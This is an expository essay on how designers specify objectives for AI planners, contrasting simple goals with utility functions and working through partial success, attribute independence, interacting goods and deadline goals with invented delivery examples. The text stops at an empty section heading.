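# Specifying objectives for AI planners: graded preferences, times and intermediate outcomes

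## Why a goal does not tell a planner enough

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out courses of action in advance for robots, unmanned vehicles and software systems that must take many steps in a sensible order. A planner searches for a course of action and evaluates it against an objective supplied by its designer. The search and the objective are separate problems, so a planner with an excellent search method but a poor objective will efficiently find unwanted plans.

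The simplest objective is a goal, a condition that the result of a plan either meets or fails to meet. A classical planning problem describes the initial state of the world, a set of actions with their effects, and the goal. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to any state that meets the goal. Classical algorithms usually also assume that the initial state is known for certain, that each action has one predictable effect, and that only the planner's actions change the world.

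Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, call this model simple goal satisfaction. To see how common it was, they searched the proceedings of the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify. Of these, 55 used simple goal satisfaction, and eight of the other twelve used an extended kind of goal like the one Haddawy and Hanks proposed. The count covers one conference series from about thirty years ago, so it doesn't measure current practice. Goals are still in use, though. Crispino, Freire and Delgado describe the stochastic shortest path problem as a widely used formalism. In this problem, a planner seeks a goal at low cost while its actions have uncertain effects.

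Haddawy and Hanks find three limits in the simple model. First, it covers only what is true when the plan ends, so it cannot express a condition that should hold all afternoon. Second, success is all or nothing. If someone asks for three library books and another reader has borrowed one, a plan that brings the other two ranks no higher than a plan that brings none. Third, all successful plans are equal, so a plan that uses a full tank of expensive fuel ranks the same as one that completes the same errands on a few litres. They point out that the classical framework allows a richer objective, but few of the algorithms of the time could handle one.

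Wellman and Doyle (1991) had made a similar complaint seven years earlier in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. A goal divides the possible states of the world into two groups, which gives a planner no basis for choosing among plans that are sure to succeed and no guidance when no plan can succeed. They illustrate this with a standard toy problem in which a hungry monkey has to get some bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took, how many bananas there are, how good they are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas, but if the goal is the only standard, even the worst way of getting bananas is acceptable.

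### Rankings and utilities

A designer has to rank outcomes to express such differences. An outcome is everything that happens in the course of a plan, including when it happens and what resources it uses. Haddawy and Hanks also call an outcome a "chronicle", a complete description of the world over time. A preference ranking is a statement of which outcomes are better than others. In the standard theory the ranking is complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

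Completeness is the more doubtful of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more living to the age of sixty. It is questionable whether a reasonable person must rank them. Completeness is much easier to accept for a set of similar options, such as investment portfolios.

When plans have certain results, a ranking of outcomes is enough, because the planner can pick the plan whose outcome ranks highest. Numbers can represent the ranking, but any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. This becomes a problem when results are uncertain and plans are compared by averaging the numbers. Suppose one plan gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first plan looks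 better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second plan now looks better. Since the same ranking can favor either plan depending on the numbers used, these averages give no reason to choose one over the other.

Numbers can guide choice under risk only if they represent how far apart outcomes are as well as their order. The usual way to measure these distances is with a lottery, an option that yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The designer offers the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies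 three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The designer can choose any zero and unit, as with temperature, but once two outcomes have values, the lotteries determine the rest.

Numbers of this kind form a utility function. The expected utility of a plan $P$ is the utility of each possible outcome $c$, weighted by the probability that the plan leads to it:

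$$EU(P) = \sum_c U(c)\,P(c \mid P)$$

Given a utility function, the planner prefers the plan with the highest expected utility. The function also covers attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers a modest but dependable plan to a brilliant one that occasionally ends in catastrophe will have different utilities from someone who would take the gamble. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe the aim of decision-theoretic planning as finding plans with high expected utility rather than plans guaranteed to reach certain goals.

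### When the chance of success is a sufficient guide

When actions have uncertain outcomes, a designer could keep the goal and instruct the planner to maximise the probability of achieving it. Haddawy and Hanks show that this agrees with maximising expected utility for every possible choice between plans only if the utility function has exactly two values, a high one for every outcome that meets the goal and a low one for every outcome that does not.

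One direction takes a line of algebra. Write $h$ for the high value, $l$ for the low value and $P(G \mid P)$ for the probability that plan $P$ meets the goal. Then

$$EU(P) = h\,P(G \mid P) + l\,\bigl(1 - P(G \mid P)\bigr) = l + (h - l)\,P(G \mid P)$$

Since $h$ is larger than $l$, expected utility rises and falls with the probability of the goal, and nothing else about the plan matters.

Suppose that two outcomes both meet the goal but one is better: a quick delivery has a utility of 1, a slow, wasteful delivery 0.6, and failure 0. A plan that is certain to end in the slow delivery has a success probability of 1 and an expected utility of 0.6. A plan with a 0.9 chance of the quick delivery and a 0.1 chance of failure is less likely to succeed, but it is the better plan because its expected utility is 0.9. However small the difference between the two deliveries, the same reversal occurs if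 the risk of failure is small enough.

A goal also treats all failures alike, which is equally harmful. Suppose success is worth 1, a mild failure 0.5 and a complete failure 0. A plan with a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.9 chance of complete failure has an expected utility of 0.1, while a plan that is certain to end in mild failure has 0.5. A planner that maximises the chance of reaching the goal will choose the first plan.

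The result concerns all conceivable pairs of plans. In a given problem, the pairs that cause trouble may never come up, so a designer could use the goal alone and lose nothing. A 1990 paper by Haddawy and Hanks explored something similar by limiting how much utility may vary among successes and among failures. Wellman and Doyle doubt that such limits will hold in practice. They argue that when there are several goals or competing concerns, variation in the other features of an outcome can exceed any fixed limit set for one goal. This seems right for most everyday tasks, where time, money and damage along the way can easily matter more than whether one condition holds at the end.

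### The outcome in between

The best and worst outcomes of a task are usually easy to name. Intermediate outcomes, which rank between complete failure and full success, are harder to specify. A draw in chess is an intermediate outcome because it is a way for the game to end, and somebody has to say how much it is worth compared with a win. A position in the middle of the game is only a stage, and it has value only because it affects the chance of a win.

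In an invented example, a robot has to bring medicine and linen to a clinic by noon, and the planner has found two plans. Plan A has a 0.9 chance of delivering both on time and otherwise delivers nothing. Plan B is certain to deliver the medicine on time and the linen 30 minutes late.

With only the goal to go by, the planner compares a 0.9 chance of success with no chance at all, and picks A. Now set full success at 1, no delivery at 0, and write $v$ for the value of medicine on time with late linen. The expected utilities are

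$$EU(A) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9 \qquad\qquad EU(B) = v$$

so B is better whenever $v$ is more than 0.9. That may well be the case. If patients need the medicine at noon and the linen is for beds that nobody will use before evening, then half an hour's delay costs very little and a one-in-ten risk of no medicine costs a great deal. If a surgeon needs the linen at noon, $v$ could be far lower and A could be the right choice. Everything turns on one number, and the statement of the goal does not contain it. Someone will have to get it by asking the people at the clinic.

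Ranking the outcomes is not enough to choose a plan either, because a ranking omits how much better one outcome is than another. Everyone may agree that full success is best, late linen second and no delivery worst. Both $v = 0.8$ and $v = 0.95$ fit that ranking, but they lead to different plans.

If the goal is relaxed so that delivering the linen by 12:30 counts as success, Plan B is certain to succeed and the planner picks it. But suppose that $v$ is 0.95 and that there is also a Plan C, which has a 0.97 chance of delivering everything on time and otherwise delivers nothing.

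| Plan | Chance of meeting the noon goal | Chance of meeting the relaxed goal | Expected utility if $v = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The right order is C, B, A. The noon goal gives C, A, B, and the relaxed goal gives B, C, A. Both are wrong, and no other cutoff would fix this, because a goal has to count the late linen as either complete failure (0) or full success (1), when its actual value is 0.95.

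Splitting the task into two goals, medicine by noon and linen by noon, helps somewhat. Wellman and Doyle propose reading a goal as a condition that is at least as good as its opposite when all else is equal. One outcome is then at least as good as another if it meets every goal the other meets and the two are otherwise the same. An outcome with both medicine and linen on time therefore ranks at least as high as one with only the medicine on time, which ranks at least as high as one with neither. But the goals don't rank medicine alone against linen alone, or show how much better one outcome is than another. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone cannot settle every choice, and that a designer has to specify how much one goal matters relative to another.

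A specification can keep the language of success and failure and still give the late linen its proper value. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that maximising expected utility is equivalent to maximising the probability of meeting a target, provided that the target is uncertain and statistically independent of the outcome. The utility of an outcome is then the probability that it meets the target. In the clinic example, $v = 0.95$ would mean a 95 per cent chance that the clinic's real requirement allows for late linen. Plan B then has a 0.95 chance of meeting the requirement and Plan A a 0.9 chance.

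This is consistent with Haddawy and Hanks, who consider a goal that is fixed and known. When the target is uncertain, the probabilities express the grading instead of the utilities, and someone still has to supply the 0.95. Bordley and LiCalzi claim as one advantage of the method that some people may find it easier to estimate the chance that a delivery will be acceptable than to put a number on its worth.

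The independence condition is also a real restriction. They give the example of two investments with the same nominal return, one of which pays it when inflation is high and the other when inflation is low. The same figure is more likely to be good enough when inflation is low, so no single utility for that figure fits both cases. The equivalence holds most reliably when outcomes differ in only one respect, such as money. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that with several attributes a utility function cannot always be written as a probability of meeting targets, although it can for certain well-known classes of function.

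### Cost as a tie-breaker

A more modest repair addresses only the third limit, that a goal treats all successful plans as equal. The designer keeps the goal in first place and uses cost only to choose between plans that are equally likely to reach it. The drawback, as *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) shows, is that the planner will accept an arbitrarily large increase in expected cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success. For example, it will choose a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9 at an expected cost of 1,000 over one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at an expected cost of 1.

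Their alternative is a utility function with two parts: a term $u(C)$ that falls as the total cost $C$ rises but stays between fixed bounds, and a bonus $K$ for reaching the goal. If $K$ is larger than the whole range of $u$, every success ranks above every failure, however expensive the success. Such a planner still does not necessarily maximise the chance of reaching the goal. With $K$ equal to the range of $u$, a plan that is certain to succeed can lose to a much cheaper plan that has at least an even chance of success. To guarantee that a plan with a 0.9 chance of success beats one with a 0.89 chance whatever the costs, $K$ has to be more than 89 times the range. So even a designer who is sure that success always matters more than cost must still decide how much risk of failure a given saving is worth.

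### What a goal is good for

Even so, planning research had good reasons to rely on goals for so long. Haddawy and Hanks describe three uses of goals in a planning system. A goal is a short and clear definition of success, much easier to communicate than a utility function. It also limits what the planner has to consider, and it sets a horizon, a point in time beyond which planning is irrelevant.

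A goal helps a planner pick out, at each step of its search, the few relevant actions from many irrelevant ones, and work out how much of a partial plan is still missing. For example, if the goal is to have the medicine at the clinic, a planner that works backwards looks for an action with that effect and finds driving the loaded robot there. The medicine must be on board for that, so the planner then looks for an action that loads it, and continues in this way back to the initial state.

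A planner could instead be guided only by a procedure that takes two outcomes and returns the better one. It would have to construct two complete plans, generate every possible outcome of each, compare them, discard the worse plan and start again. It could not judge a plan before completing it, and the comparison would not show how to improve the worse one. Wellman and Doyle add that a goal gives the planner a simple test for when to stop, since it can check whether a plan meets a condition without considering all the other plans. Determining that a plan is the best available is a much larger task.

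These advantages also hold when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Fast Value Iteration for Goal-Directed Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Zhang, 2013) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action earns a numerical reward and has a given probability of leading to each possible next state. The paper expresses the goal as a reward of 1 for declaring success in the goal state and 0 for everything else. This is the two-valued utility function in different notation, and the paper uses its structure to speed up value iteration, a common method for solving such problems.

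A designer who gives up simple goals loses useful guidance for the planner, but that guidance is less reliable than it looks. Wellman and Doyle show that when a planner breaks a compound goal into parts, the parts need not be desirable on their own, because each may have side effects that the whole does not.

How much of goal-based planning has to be given up depends on the form of the ranking. Haddawy and Hanks try to keep the goals visible inside the utility function while letting the designer add values for partial success, timing and resource use. The planner can then still work backwards from a goal and estimate how good a half-finished plan could become. An earlier paper with a similar approach, *Utility-Directed Planning*, claims that the search for the best plan can remain manageable for utility functions considerably richer than a plain goal, including ones that give credit for partial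 success and penalize resource use. The claim covers a particular class of utility functions, so a designer who wants to rely on it has to fit the ranking into that class.

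## Choosing what to rank and how several goods combine

A designer has to decide what a ranking should cover before choosing its form. The person who sets the task usually mentions only part of what matters. *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Doyle and Thomason, 1999) describes a man, Aethelred, who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60. This goal expresses only one part of a mixture of preferences and beliefs that includes growing unease about his health. A good adviser might begin by planning for retirement at 60 but would also be willing to challenge the goal.

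The designer of an AI planner needs a list of attributes, which are the ways outcomes differ that may matter. Wellman and Doyle's test for what belongs on the list is that a description of outcomes must distinguish all the consequences that the person cares about and that the planner's actions could affect. The list can therefore leave out the age of the clinic building, which may matter to the staff but which no delivery plan changes, and the colour of the packaging, which may vary from plan to plan, if nobody cares about it.

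This test brings in consequences that no goal mentions. Haddawy and Hanks group them as residual attributes, such as time, fuel, wear on equipment and money lost or gained. An attribute missing from the list does not affect the planner's choice. A plan can also interfere with other people's plans. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, discuss military transport, where one shipment reserves vehicles and warehouses that other shipments need. They suggest counting these reservations as part of the outcome and valuing them at their opportunity cost, the value of what the vehicles and warehouses could otherwise have done.

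A list can also be too long. If the price of fuel is fixed, the litres burned determine the money spent on fuel, so a designer who gives separate weights to both counts the same loss twice.

Even a short list of six attributes with five levels each gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible outcomes, too many for a designer to assign a utility to each. If the designer can value each attribute separately, 30 numbers and a rule for combining them are enough. The next step is to work out which attributes meet this condition.

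### Three kinds of independence

Decision theory has three increasingly strong conditions for valuing attributes separately. In the weakest, an attribute is *preferentially independent* of the others if a person ranks its levels in the same order whatever the levels of the other attributes. For example, delay is preferentially independent of fuel if the clinic prefers a short delay to a long one whether the robot burns a lot of fuel or a little.

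*Utility independence* requires that preferences between lotteries, too, stay the same when the other attributes change. Suppose a driver prefers more fuel to less, however far away the next filling station is. She can have 20 litres for certain or an even chance of 50 litres or nothing. If she needs 10 litres to reach the station, she chooses the 20. If she needs 40, the 20 would leave her stranded, so she prefers the gamble. She prefers more fuel to less in both cases, but her choice between the lotteries changes with the distance, so fuel is preferentially independent of distance but not utility independent of it.

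*Additive independence* holds if a person's preferences among lotteries over several attributes depend only on the separate probabilities of each attribute's levels, and not on which levels occur together. A designer can then score each attribute on its own scale, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Values can also be added across points in time in the same way, for example by counting a small amount for every hour that a goal holds.

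Additive independence implies that each attribute is utility independent of the rest, and utility independence implies preferential independence, but the converses are false. Utility independence can also hold in only one direction, so that a person's attitude to gambles over attribute A doesn't depend on attribute B, but their attitude to gambles over B does depend on A.

People can easily assume independence without noticing. Wellman and Doyle (1992) argue that giving one feature of an outcome its own utility scale amounts to asserting that the feature is utility independent of all the others. If it were not, the scale would have to change whenever the other features did.

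### Complements and substitutes

Take two goods, A and B, each with its own utility scale running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. If each is utility independent of the other, their joint utility has the form

$$u = k_A u_A + k_B u_B + k_{AB}\,u_A u_B$$

Here $k_A$ is the utility of the best level of A with the worst level of B, and $k_B$ is the utility of the best level of B with the worst level of A. Utility is scaled to be 0 when both goods are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best, so the three constants sum to 1.

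The formula follows from the fact that two utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only in their zero and unit. Since A is utility independent of B, changing the level of B can only shift and stretch the scale for A, so

$$u = g(u_B)\,u_A + h(u_B)$$

When A is at its worst, utility equals $h$, which must be a shifted and stretched version of $u_B$ that runs from 0 to $k_B$, so $h = k_B u_B$. When A is at its best, utility runs from $k_A$ to 1 as B improves, so $g + h = k_A + (1 - k_A)u_B$. Subtracting $h$ gives $g = k_A + (1 - k_A - k_B)u_B$. Substituting $g$ and $h$ gives the formula, with $k_{AB} = 1 - k_A - k_B$.

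The last constant measures how the goods interact. Consider three pairs, with invented numbers:

- Medicine for a clinic and a repaired fence at a farm some distance away. Neither affects the value of the other, so their values add, with constants of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.
- A truck that is loaded and a truck that is fuelled, for a departure at 7 a.m. Either is useless without the other. The goods are complements, with constants of 0, 0 and 1.
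- Two generators for a clinic that needs one. The first is worth 0.9 and the second is a spare that adds only 0.1. The goods are substitutes, with constants of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8.

A designer can find out which case applies by offering a choice between two lotteries. One gives an even chance of both goods or neither, and the other gives an even chance of A alone or B alone. Each good has a probability of one half in both lotteries, so the lotteries differ only in whether the goods come together.

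| Pair | Only A | Only B | Both | "Both or neither" | "One or the other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and fence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loaded and fuelled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two generators | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Someone for whom the values of the two goods simply add is indifferent between the two lotteries. For the truck, "both or neither" is better, because "one or the other" always leaves the truck unable to do its job. For the generators, "one or the other" is better, because it guarantees the clinic electricity. In general, the expected utility of "both or neither" exceeds that of "one or the other" by $k_{AB}/2$, so we can tell the sign of the interaction from which lottery someone prefers.

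Haddawy and Hanks illustrate the test with wealth and fame. They say that indifference between the two lotteries guarantees additive independence only if each attribute is already utility independent of the other and the changes matter to the person. In their example, fame has three levels: infamous, anonymous and famous. A person might be indifferent when the lotteries involve anonymity and fame, but still feel differently about being rich and infamous. Utility independence lets a designer extend the result from two levels to the third.

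*Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad* studies the generator pattern, in which a person would rather combine a good result with a bad one than risk two bad ones together. The paper proves that if people want more of every attribute and have this preference for lotteries generally, their utility function should be a weighted average of exponential functions. For a single attribute, this family includes most of the functions in common use. If a person answers this simple kind of question consistently, the answers can therefore narrow down the form of their utility function.

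Some goods interact more strongly than the generators do. Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, give the example of buying chairs. One set is useful, but a second makes the room crowded and hazardous, so having both is worse than having either one alone. If one set is worth 1 and two sets are worth 0.7, the constants are 1, 1 and −1.3. They no longer sum to 1 because having both sets is no longer the best outcome. Preferential independence also fails, because a set of chairs is an improvement only if the room doesn't already have one.

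### Keeping interacting goods in one goal

Haddawy and Hanks therefore conclude that attributes a person values independently can become separate goals, each with its own utility function. Attributes that interact should become components of a single goal, and the designer assigns values to their combinations. For the truck, the single goal has a value of 1 if the truck is both loaded and fuelled and 0 otherwise.

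The values inside a goal can also be graded. In another of their examples, a robot should put block B on top of a red block. Having B on a red block is worth 1, on a block of another colour 0.7, and on nothing 0, regardless of any red blocks elsewhere. Red therefore adds value only when B is on the red block. These three values describe the preference exactly, whereas two separate goals, "B is on something" and "something is red", would give credit for a red block with nothing on it.

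Their rule leaves some room for interaction between separate goals. They assume that the goals and the residual costs are mutually utility independent, meaning that every group of them is utility independent of the rest. The overall utility $U$ is then either a weighted sum of the separate utilities $U_i$, with weights $k_i$ that add up to 1, or a product form:

$$1 + kU = \prod_i \left(1 + k\,k_i U_i\right)$$

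The goals are complements if the weights add up to less than 1, which makes $k$ positive, and substitutes if they add up to more than 1, which makes $k$ negative. But there is only one $k$, so every pair of goals has to interact in the same direction. If a task includes both loading and fueling a truck, which are complements, and running a pair of generators, which are substitutes, the designer has to combine at least one of the pairs into a single goal. Loading and fueling would have to be combined anyway, because loading matters when the tank is full but not when it is empty, and that change from indifference to preference violates utility independence.

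Checking six attributes for mutual utility independence directly means testing 62 groups. Haddawy and Hanks cite a theorem showing that, if the attributes are listed in a row, it is enough for each neighbouring pair to be utility independent of the rest, which takes five checks. They concede that even this is impossible to verify for many problems, and that in practice analysts ask about a few points and then ask some general questions.

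Planning researchers have also developed ways of handling many small interactions at once. Research on partial satisfaction planning, in which a planner with limited resources chooses which goals to pursue, had assumed until then that the values of goals simply add up. Do, Benton and colleagues, in *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, object that many real problems do not allow this. Their alternative, which Russell and Holden adopt, is generalised additive independence. The designer divides the goals into small groups, gives a value to each combination within a group, and adds the values of the groups:

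$$u(S) = \sum_i f_i(S \cap G_i)$$

where $S$ is the set of goals that a plan achieves, $G_i$ is a group of goals and $f_i$ is the table of values for that group. Ten yes-or-no goals have 1,024 combinations. If they fall into five interacting pairs, the designer needs only five tables of four entries each. The groups may overlap, so a goal can interact with one goal in one group and with a different goal in another. For a planetary rover, Russell and Holden suggest that a photograph and a rock sample from the same site should together be worth more than the sum of their separate values, and one small table can express that.

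They subtract the cost of the actions from this total to get a plan's net benefit. Subtracting assumes additive independence, because it makes a litre of fuel worth the same whichever goals the plan achieves. In their experiments on problems from international planning competitions, a solver for logical formulas handled such utilities competitively, and in some domains it solved two to three times as many subproblems as a method based on integer programming. But they generated the utility functions at random, so the experiments provide evidence about solvers and don't show whether people's preferences fall into conveniently small groups.

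The groups may also change from one task to the next. Estlin and Gaines of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory point out in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals* that the same combination of goals can raise a goal's utility in one problem and lower it in another. A table of interactions that worked for one mission therefore needs checking before it is used for the next.

Groups can also be nested. In their 1992 paper, Wellman and Doyle describe a cargo shipment with seven attributes: bulk cargo moved, money spent, lateness, vehicles, facilities, crews and safety. They suppose that a designer has separate scales for cargo and safety, a joint scale for money and lateness, another for money and all three kinds of resource, and one for vehicles and facilities. Because money belongs to two of these groups, a theorem about overlapping groups allows the designer to value money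 by itself, lateness by itself and the resources as a block. Within that block, vehicles and facilities must be valued together. Wellman and Doyle do not claim that real shipments have these relations, but their example shows how a few judgements about groups can determine the form of the whole utility function.

### Value and feasibility

Two goals can conflict in practice even when the value of achieving one doesn't depend on achieving the other. Haddawy and Hanks imagine a truck that should be at the depot by noon and should also be clean. The only road to the depot is muddy, and there is nowhere to wash the truck on arrival, so there may be no plan that achieves both. This conflict belongs in the planner's model of what its actions do. If a clean truck is worth the same whether or not it arrives on time, the two goals are still utility independent, and the designer can keep them separate.

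Suppose the designer notices the conflict and gives "clean and on time" a low value, thinking it will never happen. This causes no problem until someone paves the road. The planner can then deliver a clean truck by noon, but the ranking doesn't favor doing so. The opposite mistake is to assume that two goods are worth more together because they are easy to achieve together.

Costs interact too. If a robot is already driving to the clinic with medicine, bringing linen on the same trip adds little to the cost of the plan. A patent application, *Method for solving model-based planning with goal utility dependencies*, treats combining these cost interactions with utility interactions as one of the main technical challenges. The planner can calculate the cost of the shared trip, but the designer has to specify how much the linen is worth to a clinic that already has its medicine.

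### Better when all else is equal

A ranking of this kind can still include goals if they are understood in Wellman and Doyle's sense, as conditions that are at least as good as their opposites when all else is equal. Without that qualification, every outcome that meets a goal would have to be at least as good as every outcome that does not, which does not work when there is more than one goal.

*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves this in a theorem called "No tradeoffs". *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) illustrates it with jobs. Suppose that every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. Then a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours because of the pay, and the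 reverse is true because of the hours, so the two must be equally good. Someone with both preferences could not consistently add that they would put up with long hours for high pay. The same argument makes all partial successes equal, however many goals there are.

The all-else-equal reading avoids this by comparing only jobs that differ in one respect. It is close to preferential independence, but it allows the preference to disappear in some circumstances. Under this reading, "the truck is loaded" counts as a goal because loading the truck is better when the tank is full and no worse when it is empty.

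Each good in the three pairs above is a goal in this sense, so a list of goals does not distinguish complements from substitutes.

Achieving a goal also does not always improve matters. Having the truck at the depot is better than not having it there if everything else is the same, but taking the muddy road changes other things too.

### The raincoat

Whether a condition counts as a goal can depend on how the designer describes outcomes. Wellman and Doyle show this with outcomes that have three features: whether I am wearing a raincoat, whether I am in the rain, and whether my dog has fleas. I prefer not to be in the rain and prefer my dog not to have fleas. I prefer to wear the raincoat if I am in the rain and not to wear it otherwise.

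If the three features are the attributes, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing the raincoat nor going without it is a goal, because wearing it is worse indoors and going without it is worse in the rain.

Now suppose that the designer replaces the attribute "out in the rain" with two others, "wearing a coat and not in the rain" and "not wearing a coat and not in the rain". Leaving out the dog, the four possible situations look like this:

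| Situation | Wearing a coat | Coat, not in rain | No coat, not in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a coat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain without a coat | no | no | no |
| Out of the rain with a coat | yes | yes | no |
| Out of the rain without a coat | no | no | yes |

The new attributes describe the same situations. To judge whether wearing a coat is a goal, the designer must find two situations that differ only in the first column. Only the top two rows qualify, and in both of them it is raining on me. The coat is better there, so wearing a raincoat has become a goal, even though my preferences have not changed. This happens because the new attributes make it impossible to change the coat without changing another attribute when I am out of the rain.

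The example is artificial, but Wellman and Doyle prove that the same problem arises whenever a condition is sometimes better and sometimes worse than its opposite. One choice of attributes makes the condition a goal, and another makes its opposite a goal. They also prove that if a condition is a goal under attributes whose levels can occur in every combination, it is a goal under any other choice of attributes for the rest of the outcome. This gives designers some protection, but the attributes in the table don't meet the requirement, because nobody can both wear a coat and not wear one. Designers should be suspicious of goals derived from attributes with impossible combinations like this.

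All-else-equal comparisons can also miss preferences when some combinations are impossible. In an example from Doyle and Wellman, each person is either short and fat, or else medium or tall in height and trim or thin in build. Taller is better, and so is thinner. These two statements don't rank the short, fat person below anyone, because everyone else differs from that person in both height and build. The ranking seems obvious to a reader, but a system that relies on all-else-equal comparisons can't derive it without another statement or an imaginary person in between.

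### Subgoals that are not worth having

Wellman and Doyle pointed out that a valid goal can have undesirable parts, and Doyle and colleagues give a ranking that shows how. With two conditions, $p$ and $q$, having both is best, having neither is second, having only $p$ is third and having only $q$ is worst.

For instance, a robot might have to move a refrigerator and the vaccine inside it to a new clinic. If both arrive, the move succeeds. If neither leaves, the vaccine stays cold at the old clinic. If only the refrigerator arrives, the vaccine spoils at the old clinic. If only the vaccine arrives, it spoils at the new clinic, which also lacks the refrigerator. Moving both is a goal, but moving the refrigerator is not, because when the vaccine stays behind it is better for the refrigerator to stay too.

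A planner that adopts "refrigerator at the new clinic" as a subgoal may still find a good plan, since every successful plan has to meet that condition. But if it treats the subgoal as valuable in itself and has time for only one journey, it will move the refrigerator and count this as half a success. According to Doyle and colleagues, a planner that reasons this way either risks acting against the underlying preferences or has tacitly replaced them with different ones. Decomposing goals is often a useful way to search, and Doyle and Wellman ask only that designers recognise the risk. A designer can let the planner use subgoals to find plans while judging the finished plans by the value of the whole combination.

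### When independence fails

One objection is that independence rarely holds exactly. Medicine and linen can affect each other's value, as can speed and fuel, or cleanliness and punctuality, and a designer who looks hard enough will probably find an exception to every independence claim. Wellman and Doyle offer three replies and apply all three to the raincoat.

One way to handle dependence between attributes is to build the exception into the attribute. "Wearing a raincoat" is not a goal, but "either not out in the rain or wearing a raincoat" is, if the other attributes are chosen suitably. Haddawy and Hanks use a numerical version of this idea. A warehouse needs 100 tons of tomatoes and has no use for more, so the value of an extra delivery depends on how much has already arrived. They redefine the attribute to count only the tons in each delivery that keep the total at or below 100. If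 95 tons have arrived and 10 more come, the last delivery counts as 5. Any surplus then has no value by definition, which removes this source of dependence.

Another solution is to rank outcomes by a more fundamental attribute. People wear raincoats in the rain to stay dry, and being dry is better than being wet whatever the weather. This is often the most satisfying solution, but it requires the planner to predict how wet a person gets with and without a coat. The interaction between coat and weather has moved from the ranking into the planner's model of the world. That is an improvement if the model is reliable, because facts about rain are easier to check than preferences, but not if the fundamental attribute is something like a patient's comfort, which a delivery robot has little means of predicting.

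The designer can also state the goal conditionally, such as "when out in the rain, wear a raincoat." Conditional preference networks are a graphical notation for collections of such statements. This statement doesn't specify whether to go out in the rain, so when the planner's own actions determine which condition applies, the designer must also compare outcomes across conditions. Doyle and Wellman also mention a proposal by Craig Boutilier to compare outcomes when all else is *normal*. Such a preference holds by default, with exceptions in unusual situations, whereas an all-else-equal preference must hold in every situation.

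If none of these works, the designer may treat the attributes as independent anyway. In their 1992 paper, Wellman and Doyle say this can be reasonable when the savings in computation outweigh the harm from possible errors. The size of the errors depends on the available plans. Suppose the designer gives each of the two generators a weight of 0.5 and adds. If every plan delivers both generators or neither, the sum ranks the plans correctly. But suppose one plan is certain to deliver a single generator, and another has a 0.6 chance of delivering both and otherwise delivers none. The sum scores the safe plan 0.5 and the risky one 0.6, although their true expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Raising both weights equally doesn't help, because the risky plan still scores 1.2 times as much as the safe one. Before using a sum, a designer should therefore check the true value of outcomes in which a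 plan delivers one good without the other.

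## Stating preferences about when things happen

Designers can also use weights and sums for time, by treating a ton of tomatoes at noon and a ton at midnight as different goods. But timing multiplies the number of possible outcomes. Five possible delivery sizes in each of 40 minutes give $5^{40}$ combinations, or about $9 \times 10^{27}$. Haddawy and Hanks therefore divide a goal into a static component, which describes what the plan should achieve, and a temporal component, which describes when. In "deliver two tons of material to the depot by noon", the static component is the number of tons at the depot, and the temporal component is the noon deadline and the value of later deliveries.

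Temporal goals include deadline goals and maintenance goals. A *deadline goal* requires a condition to be true by a certain time, such as having two tons of rocks at the depot by 2 p.m. A *maintenance goal* requires a condition to stay true throughout an interval, such as keeping the temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. until 5 p.m. A single objective can combine the two, such as getting vaccine to a clinic by noon without letting it warm up on the way.

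A deadline goal has a *horizon*, a time after which achieving it brings no benefit. Haddawy and Hanks admit that this excludes goals whose value shrinks towards zero without reaching it, but they think most practical problems have some time after which the goal no longer matters.

They use "deadline" to mean the earliest time at which achieving the goal has value, whereas most people mean the latest acceptable time. The difference is small in practice, because in their delivery example a load that arrives early counts as if it arrived at the deadline. A delivery is therefore worth most if it arrives by the deadline, less if it arrives later, and nothing after the horizon.

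### A weight for every minute

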